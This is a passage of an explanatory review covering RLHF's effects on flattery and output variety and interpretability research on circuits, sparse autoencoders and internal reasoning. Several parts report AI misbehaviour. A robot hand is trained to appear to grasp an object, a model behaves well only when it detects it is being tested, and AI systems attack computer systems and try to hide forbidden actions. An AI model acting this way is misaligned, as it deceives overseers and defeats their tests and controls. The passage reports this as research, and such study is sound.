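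These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues. Raters' average preference for agreement can be small because they favour agreement on some questions and correction on others, and optimization will then increase flattery on the questions where they prefer agreement. But the differences between the three collections suggest that whether people reward flattery depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

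Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found causes of inappropriate agreement other than human raters. When an AI judge graded answers by rubrics that stressed values such as empathy, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than under rubrics that played those values down. They had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. Across 14 finished models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without further training.

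Better-chosen raters might fix much of this. Casper and colleagues separate problems that better methods could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones that require something else. One fundamental problem is that a reward model learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is good. In one experiment they cite, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. This limit comes from the raters rather than the network, and it gets worse as models do work that people struggle to check.

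### Loss of variety

Models trained on preferences also tend to give similar answers each time someone asks the same question. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that this happens because RLHF vastly over-represents the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two synonyms. A reward model that matches their preferences scores that word 0.41 points higher. With c at 0.1 in the formulas above, training multiplies the odds of the preferred word by about 58, so a model that used to choose each word half the time now picks the preferred one 98% of the time.

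That effect is real, but it may not be the main one in practice. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at every stage of Olmo 3's training. The numbers below show that variety as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
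| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. The Think version lost the most at that stage, probably because all its examples came from two other AI models. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did little harm. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike.

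The reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 rewarded answers that a program could check, so the table doesn't show what reinforcement learning on human preferences would have done. It does show that several training stages can make a model repetitive, so the problem can't be attributed to RLHF alone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can make output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Human raters also tend to favour text that the base model already assigns a high probability, and collecting more preferences doesn't remove this bias.

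*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse instead to maximizing the average reward, whoever supplies it. The 93% figure for RL-Zero is evidence against this being the main cause in Olmo 3. On school-level maths, though, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version, so the explanation may be right for tasks with one dominant solution method.

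### What has joined human feedback

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback used in training. OpenAI's 2025 account describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Olmo 3's training uses DPO on preferences, some of them judged by an AI model, and then reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The reinforcement learning has no drift penalty.

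Checkable rewards don't depend on raters' tastes, but they only work for tasks that a program can check. Even for those tasks, Shapira and colleagues note that a checker that favours wrong answers is badly specified, and their formula applies to it as it does to a reward model. AI judges bring back the original problem in another form, because someone still has to write down what a good answer is.

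### Findings about models and findings about the method

The work on over-optimization is the most precise science to come out of RLHF, but it reveals surprisingly little about language models. Best-of-n produces the same rise and fall without changing the language model, because it only chooses among finished answers. The theory of Aouad and colleagues involves no neural network. It models answers as random numbers and describes how well someone can pick a large one from noisy comparisons. That is probably why the result transfers so well, and it is useful to anyone who trains a model on a learned reward. The finding about networks is that larger reward models, which are themselves language models, were more robust to optimization.

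The theory of flattery explains how a small bias grows, given the bias and the original model's habits, but not why a model would agree with a false claim in the first place. The research on variety has mostly taught people about training data.

The findings about hidden abilities reveal more about the models themselves. A base model can have skills it rarely shows, so a simple test may badly underestimate its abilities. InstructGPT also generalized in a way that its training didn't obviously require. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little involved code, yet it often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs. Something it learned about following instructions must have applied to other languages and to code. Ouyang and colleagues reported this from hand-picked examples and didn't explain it. They couldn't have explained it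 by comparing answers, since models that behave alike can work differently inside.

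## What has interpretability found out about how networks compute?

Interpretability researchers mostly look for features and circuits inside networks. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for a concept or property, such as a curved line or Arabic text. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation, such as recognising a car from its wheels and windows.

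### Circuits in image models

Some of the first circuits that researchers described in detail came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. It reports that some neurons in an early layer respond to curved lines, each at a different orientation.

The weights show how these neurons work. Each curve neuron takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. For detectors with the same orientation as the neuron, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small or negative weights around them. Detectors with the opposite orientation get negative weights. The neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

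A larger circuit recognises dogs' heads. Over three layers, it has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later neuron combines them and responds to both. This structure was more orderly than the researchers expected, since the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

If the explanation of the curve neurons is right, a person should be able to build similar neurons by setting the weights by hand instead of training a network. Olah and colleagues set all the weights this way, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole algorithm and its reconstruction as an artificial network. The explanation passed a demanding test, although programmers already had other ways to detect curves.

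Curve detectors also appear in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, three image models with different designs. These models also contain neurons that researchers hadn't expected, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, apparently to detect the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues called their evidence across models anecdotal because they had compared only a few simple features. They also accepted that a rigorous statement about one small circuit covers very little of what the whole network does.

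### How a model copies what came next last time

Language models are harder to interpret, partly because they move information between words. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads these lists and adds to the numbers in them. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens' lists to later ones. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token it could copy from, then copies mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

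An induction head uses this mechanism to continue a pattern. For example, the text so far might be "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token.

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the list of the token after it. The list for "sat" now records that the word before it was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head is working on the second "cat". Its query matches tokens that came straight after an earlier "cat", so it attends to "sat".
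3. It copies "sat" towards the output, which makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

Once the model has written "sat", the same steps produce "on", then the rest of the sentence. The rule requires no knowledge of cats. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by showing the model a random string of tokens twice, so that knowledge of English can't help. The circuit needs two layers because a head in an ordinary transformer can't find "the token after cat" unless a head in an earlier layer has recorded which token came before each one.

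Induction heads copy repeated phrases. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads were also responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They measured in-context learning as the average prediction error at the 50th token minus the average error at the 500th.

The first evidence is that induction heads appeared during the same period of training in which in-context learning improved. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. (A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.) For large models, this period came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Models with one layer, which can't form induction heads, never developed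 much in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting "Dursley" when the name came up again. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction would produce that mistake, but it isn't obvious that a general improvement in reading would. Still, many other things could have changed in the same period.

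Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Here j is the token's position, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With this change, one head can find "the token after cat" without relying on an earlier layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. Both happened. This is much better evidence than the timing, because the experiment could easily have had a different result.

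Finally, the researchers removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning, apparently because it made ordinary prediction worse and so left more room for context to improve it. The study covered 34 models and more than 50,000 head removals.

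"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no experiments that removed heads from its full-scale models, because the computation required grows faster than model size. It describes the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as correlational and of medium strength. It also reports heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-string test and did more abstract work. One helped with translation by attending to the next word in another language. Another matched lines of text that followed the same template, and put about 65% of its attention in the right places. Induction heads therefore exist in large models, but it was still uncertain how much of those models' in-context learning they account for.

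In-context learning lets users give a model a new task without retraining it, so people interested only in capabilities also had a reason to study it. Olsson and colleagues say they were motivated by safety, especially the concern that dangerous behaviour might also appear abruptly during training.

### More features than neurons

Circuits are easiest to understand when each neuron responds to only one feature, but many neurons respond to several. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them has to cover 25 possible connections between features.

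Olah and colleagues traced how one such mixture forms. In one layer, a single neuron detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no car neuron, and the network instead spreads "car" over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network could evidently tell cars from dogs, because the earlier layer had a neuron for cars alone. Olah and colleagues suggested that it mixes them to save neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network overlaps features to store more of them than it has neurons.

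Two neurons whose outputs can be positive or negative could hold five features. The two outputs are coordinates on a plane, and each feature has its own direction on that plane, 72 degrees from its neighbours, like the corners of a pentagon. A later layer can then read a feature by measuring how far the activity extends in its direction.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
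|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the later layer subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, it correctly leaves only feature 1 in the first case. In the second case, it wrongly removes features 1 and 3 and leaves only feature 2, which was not present.

The scheme is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in about 0.1% of inputs, compared with 81% if each appears in half of them. Most concepts are rare. Few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge, for example. Adding neurons also makes room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

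Small trained networks behave as this reasoning predicts. When five features are all common, a network with only two dimensions stores the two most important and drops the others. As the features get rarer, it stores four as two opposite pairs, and then all five as a pentagon. This is a good quantitative theory of toy networks. The car circuit was one suggestive case in a real network, but researchers have since questioned how well the theory fits real networks.

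A neuron that responds to several unrelated features doesn't prove superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives a simple counterexample. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the second loss is lower, training favors a neuron that responds to two unrelated features, even without superposition.

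This argument and their own failed experiments persuaded Bricken and colleagues that forcing a language model to use few neurons at a time wouldn't make its neurons understandable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead limits the connections between neurons, by training models in which most weights are zero. The resulting circuits are unusually easy to understand, but the models are less capable for their size. It also remains difficult to keep the models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is far smaller than frontier models.

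### Separating the features

Bricken and colleagues instead trained an ordinary model and separated its features afterwards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break another network's activity into many features, few of them active at once. Call the activity at one token x, a list of numbers. The autoencoder first computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

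ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activity:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant list of numbers, and n is the number of features, usually much larger than the length of x. Training minimizes the average of

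‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is a penalty on feature activity, weighted by λ, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each token with few features. This version comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce it by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

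The penalty on feature activity tends to make the autoencoder miss weak features and understate strong ones. If one feature is active alone, with a direction of length 1 and an ideal activity of r, the total (r − f)² + λf is lowest when the recorded activity f is r − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 5, the value Templeton and colleagues used, the autoencoder would drop a feature whose ideal activity was 2 and record 7.5 for one whose ideal activity was 10.

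Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and mostly studied a set of 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron matches this feature. The closest one responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

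The feature also affects what the model does, since setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained without the model's predictions, so the feature couldn't have been selected for this effect. To test whether the feature was specific to one network, the researchers trained a second transformer from different random starting weights. It had a matching Arabic feature, and the two features' activities had a correlation of 0.91. Features for DNA sequences and Hebrew matched about as well. But both transformers had the same design and training data, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

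Those examples were hand-picked. To check more typical features, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite understandable. The researchers also shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. It mostly found features for single tokens and others that made little sense, which suggests that the better features reflect something the original transformer had learned.

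It is less clear how much of the model the features explain. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with the rebuilt version, the model kept 79% of this layer's benefit to its predictions. With a set of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The researchers warn against reading too much into these percentages, since explaining the last few points may take a huge number of rare features.

A one-layer model is a very weak language model, so the method might have failed on a useful one. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in that layer's activity.

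One feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to errors in computer code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not to misspellings in English prose. Claude predicted an error message when the researchers turned this feature up on correct code, and when they turned it down on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the fault.

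These interventions are strong evidence that the labels describe something the model uses. But the catalogue was far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers could find features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it came up in text, and the frequency needed fell predictably as the number of working features grew. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working features.

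The underlying mathematics is a standard method called dictionary learning, which alignment researchers didn't invent. Other groups were trying sparse autoencoders on language models at about the same time, but Bricken and colleagues say that some of them were responding to Anthropic's earlier work on superposition, so their work wasn't entirely independent.

### Tracing one answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) maps how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. The maps are called attribution graphs. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to connect Dallas directly with Austin.

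To find out, they built a replacement for the parts of the model that contain its neurons, using 30 million features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The replacement doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so they added terms to correct its errors on this prompt. They kept the original model's attention patterns and didn't try to explain them. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, removed the minor contributions, and grouped similar features by hand.

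The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas". "Texas" and "capital" both led to features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from "Dallas" towards "Austin", so the model was using both the path through "Texas" and the shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model, choosing the groups before they saw the effects. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give an answer that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

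That last result is hard to explain unless the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but it covers only one type of question in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They call the cases existence proofs, and they suspect but can't guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere.

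### What heads do outside the laboratory prompt

Anthropic's researchers have also used features to re-examine attention heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that shows what a head does across ordinary text. Using it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match looser patterns.

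One of the looser heads matches rhymes. If one line of a poem ends with "dream" and a later one with "gleam", the head at "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream". The feature that guides it represents the vowel sound at the end of a line rather than a particular word. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Olsson and colleagues had guessed in 2022 that induction heads in large models match similar things as well as identical ones. This case confirms the guess in a commercial model and shows how the matching works, though it doesn't settle how much in-context learning depends on such heads.

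Other heads are harder to describe simply. One was already known to help the model track the length of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When the researchers tested every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although it had seemed to follow a simple rule for 1000 to 1999. The limit was not visible in their maps of the head's features.

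The researchers had more success with a head that seemed to connect places and people. After trying a few sentences, they suspected that it picks out the item that doesn't belong. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed four of a country's cities and wrongly included one foreign city. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others in 98% of the sentences, compared with 20% expected by chance. The weights explain this behaviour because they turn a country's query away from the keys of its own cities, although the model otherwise represents a country and its cities as similar. But many examples from ordinary text don't clearly fit the rule, and the researchers think they have found only part of what the head does.

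Superposition is still an obstacle to the hope of reading a whole model as people read a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which describes this hope, explains that a neuron shared by several features contributes to them differently in different contexts. There has been some progress on predicting the effects of interventions. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report preliminary evidence in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

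### A small workspace for reasoning

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) argues that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, and a much larger amount of processing that they can't use in these ways. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the difference between thoughts that people can put into words and the automatic processing that keeps people upright.

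The researchers found these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the model's activity would affect the words that the model produces now or later. It averages this effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activity at one token in the chosen layer, and h_final is the activity in the last layer at that token or a later one. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of the words this activity tends to make the model say. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model could say in general, rather than what it is about to say in one sentence.

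When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its middle layers yield the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This repeats the Texas and California experiment with a simpler tool and a newer model. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new component 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

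The model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs. Swapping the answers themselves worked only in later layers than swapping the animals did. If the "spider" component already contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth in the network.

A further experiment distinguishes this kind of reasoning from routine processing. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Ordinary conversation wouldn't have revealed that the model has the passage's language available in two ways, and that writing Spanish doesn't depend on the representation it uses to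 answer questions about Spanish.

The workspace seems to occupy roughly the middle 55% of the network's layers. It typically holds about 25 words at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but it has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. The researchers measured the model's representation of an intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the workspace and the rest. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so in 28%, and that fell to 6% when the researchers blocked the change from entering the workspace later.

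If the account is right, suppressing the workspace should damage reasoning and leave simpler skills intact, which is mostly what happened. With the workspace heavily suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on school-level maths fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

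The account also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. As predicted, its behaviour improved in the original, uninterrupted situations, which it had not been directly trained on. Removing the new representations from the workspace mostly undid the improvement.

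The lens only covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 types of question made the intended answer the model's top answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Success depended largely on how strongly the original concept appeared in the workspace before the swap, so the failures were at least partly predictable.

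RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, lists two other results from that spring: a finding that Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts that influence its output, and a method for training Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) regard the workspace as a landmark in consciousness research because it gives them a testable version of a theory about the human brain. The researchers who found the workspace take no position on whether Claude has experiences. For the science of neural networks, it matters more whether the workspace exists outside Claude. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose commentary appears in the same collection as Dehaene and Naccache's, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters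 anyone can download and study.

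## How well have interpretability's findings held up?

Researchers put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders after 2023, but the features they found proved less reliable than they first seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that the first successes attracted tens of millions of dollars to the field, but that disappointment had set in by 2024–2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to unrelated text.

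The difference between the maps isn't surprising, because the training objective doesn't determine a single correct list of features. For example, an autoencoder might represent a concept with one feature, active at 10. Two features that point in the same direction, each active at 5, would rebuild the network's activity equally well and incur the same penalty. Two teams can therefore get different lists even if neither makes a mistake.

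### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A more serious problem is that autoencoders seem to find good features even in models with random weights, which should have few. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made copies of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and gave the copies random weights. They then trained autoencoders on the originals and the copies and compared the features.

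To score a feature, a language model reads passages where the feature is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of bridges". It then reads more passages with some words marked, and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. A good description should let it do much better than guessing.

Heap and colleagues found that, in many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. They also ran a control in which each word entered the network as new random numbers every time it appeared. Features from the control scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores.

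The control helps explain the result. A network with random weights scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word "bridge", which is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about bridges. Features in the random networks did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. This measure is crude, since the meaningless features in the control also responded to a wide range of tokens, but it shows a difference that the usual scores did not.

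Bricken and colleagues had made a similar check in 2023, and their one-layer transformer passed it. Heap and colleagues found that the gap was clearer in their smallest models and narrowed as the models got larger. So the earlier check was sound, but its result didn't hold for the larger models that people most want to understand. Heap and colleagues' result may not hold for other kinds of data, since earlier researchers had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

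*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the network, freezing some of its parts, such as the directions of the features, at random values and training only the rest. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on all four kinds of test, including tests of how accurately they rebuilt the network's activity and how easy their features were to describe. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

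The result from random networks casts less doubt on experiments in which changing a feature changed the model's answers. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude describe itself as the bridge, and a network with random weights has no sensible answers to change. But a simple prompt can also make Claude talk about the bridge, so researchers had to compare the autoencoder with easier methods for the same task to show that it was worth training.

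### Losing to simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and eventually made such comparisons. One of the simpler methods is a linear probe. Researchers collect passages with and without some concept, record the model's activity x on each, and find weights w and a constant b that make

w · x + b

positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. Another is a steering vector, which is the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting prompts. Adding this difference to the activity pushes the model towards the first prompt's meaning, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

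The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would rely on the right evidence, and so keep working on text unlike its training examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this prediction was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget particular knowledge. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) says that autoencoders performed worse than probes and steering vectors whenever researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Autoencoders were much better at producing hypotheses that nobody had thought of. For example, they helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing.

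The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years, did no better than this vector.

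This result was useful, but researchers learned little from it about how Sonnet recognises a test. The DeepMind team also warns that it is hard to verify in such experiments that removing the model's awareness of the test, rather than some side effect, changed its behaviour.

### Two laboratories change course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would work on problems where it could measure success. The team was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made in reverse-engineering. Autoencoders still made significant errors in reconstructing a network's activity, and these errors showed no sign of going away. Models had also begun to work through long tasks with outside tools, so there was much more computation to explain.

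Another of its reasons is that when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate. The removed part may therefore have been producing the behavior even if nothing changes without it. This makes negative results from older removal experiments weaker than they look, but positive results, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento in the previous section, are less affected.

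The team now tries to test its ideas on "proxy tasks", objective tasks that can be done today and resemble those that will matter later. In one, some researchers secretly train a goal into a model and others try to find it. The team regrets not working this way in early 2024, when it mostly tried to lower its autoencoders' reconstruction error. It had no way to judge the method's usefulness from an error that was smaller but still not zero.

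The post describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Nanda seems more pessimistic elsewhere. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts, but now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's answers and written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked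 real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know what the models were "thinking" when they did this.

These two reasons concern Anthropic's needs and don't imply that earlier findings were wrong. The team is also continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize. DeepMind's announcement is more of an assessment of past work.

The scientific claim depends partly on whether the new approach will still produce understanding, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that it won't. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and if researchers judge them against methods that take few resources and ignore a model's internals, only the work that wins the comparison will survive. The steering vector for Sonnet fits this complaint quite well.

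But the DeepMind team also counts a prediction as a proxy task if it follows from a hypothesis and could turn out false. In its example, if a single direction in a model's activity controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. If the field had insisted on more of these ordinary scientific tests in 2023, it would probably have found out sooner how little the autoencoder scores meant.

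### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers expected autoencoders to untangle superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped assemble the evidence for superposition, argued that researchers had misread it. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire. His essay, described in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, returns to the best-known example in *Zoom In*, the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

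Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's pointed face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. He revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

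He calls this process "recursive generalization". A neuron first responds to one pattern, then extends to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. Under superposition, by contrast, the things really would be unrelated.

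Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, gives a made-up example that also shows the danger of this way of thinking. In it, a neuron responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which are produced in Italy. But Italy produces so many things that a determined reader could find a similar link for almost any list. The V-shape explanation is better because it also predicts what the neuron should ignore. To be convincing, each new explanation needs the same sort of check, preferably on images or text that its author hasn't seen.

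### Counting neurons with one meaning

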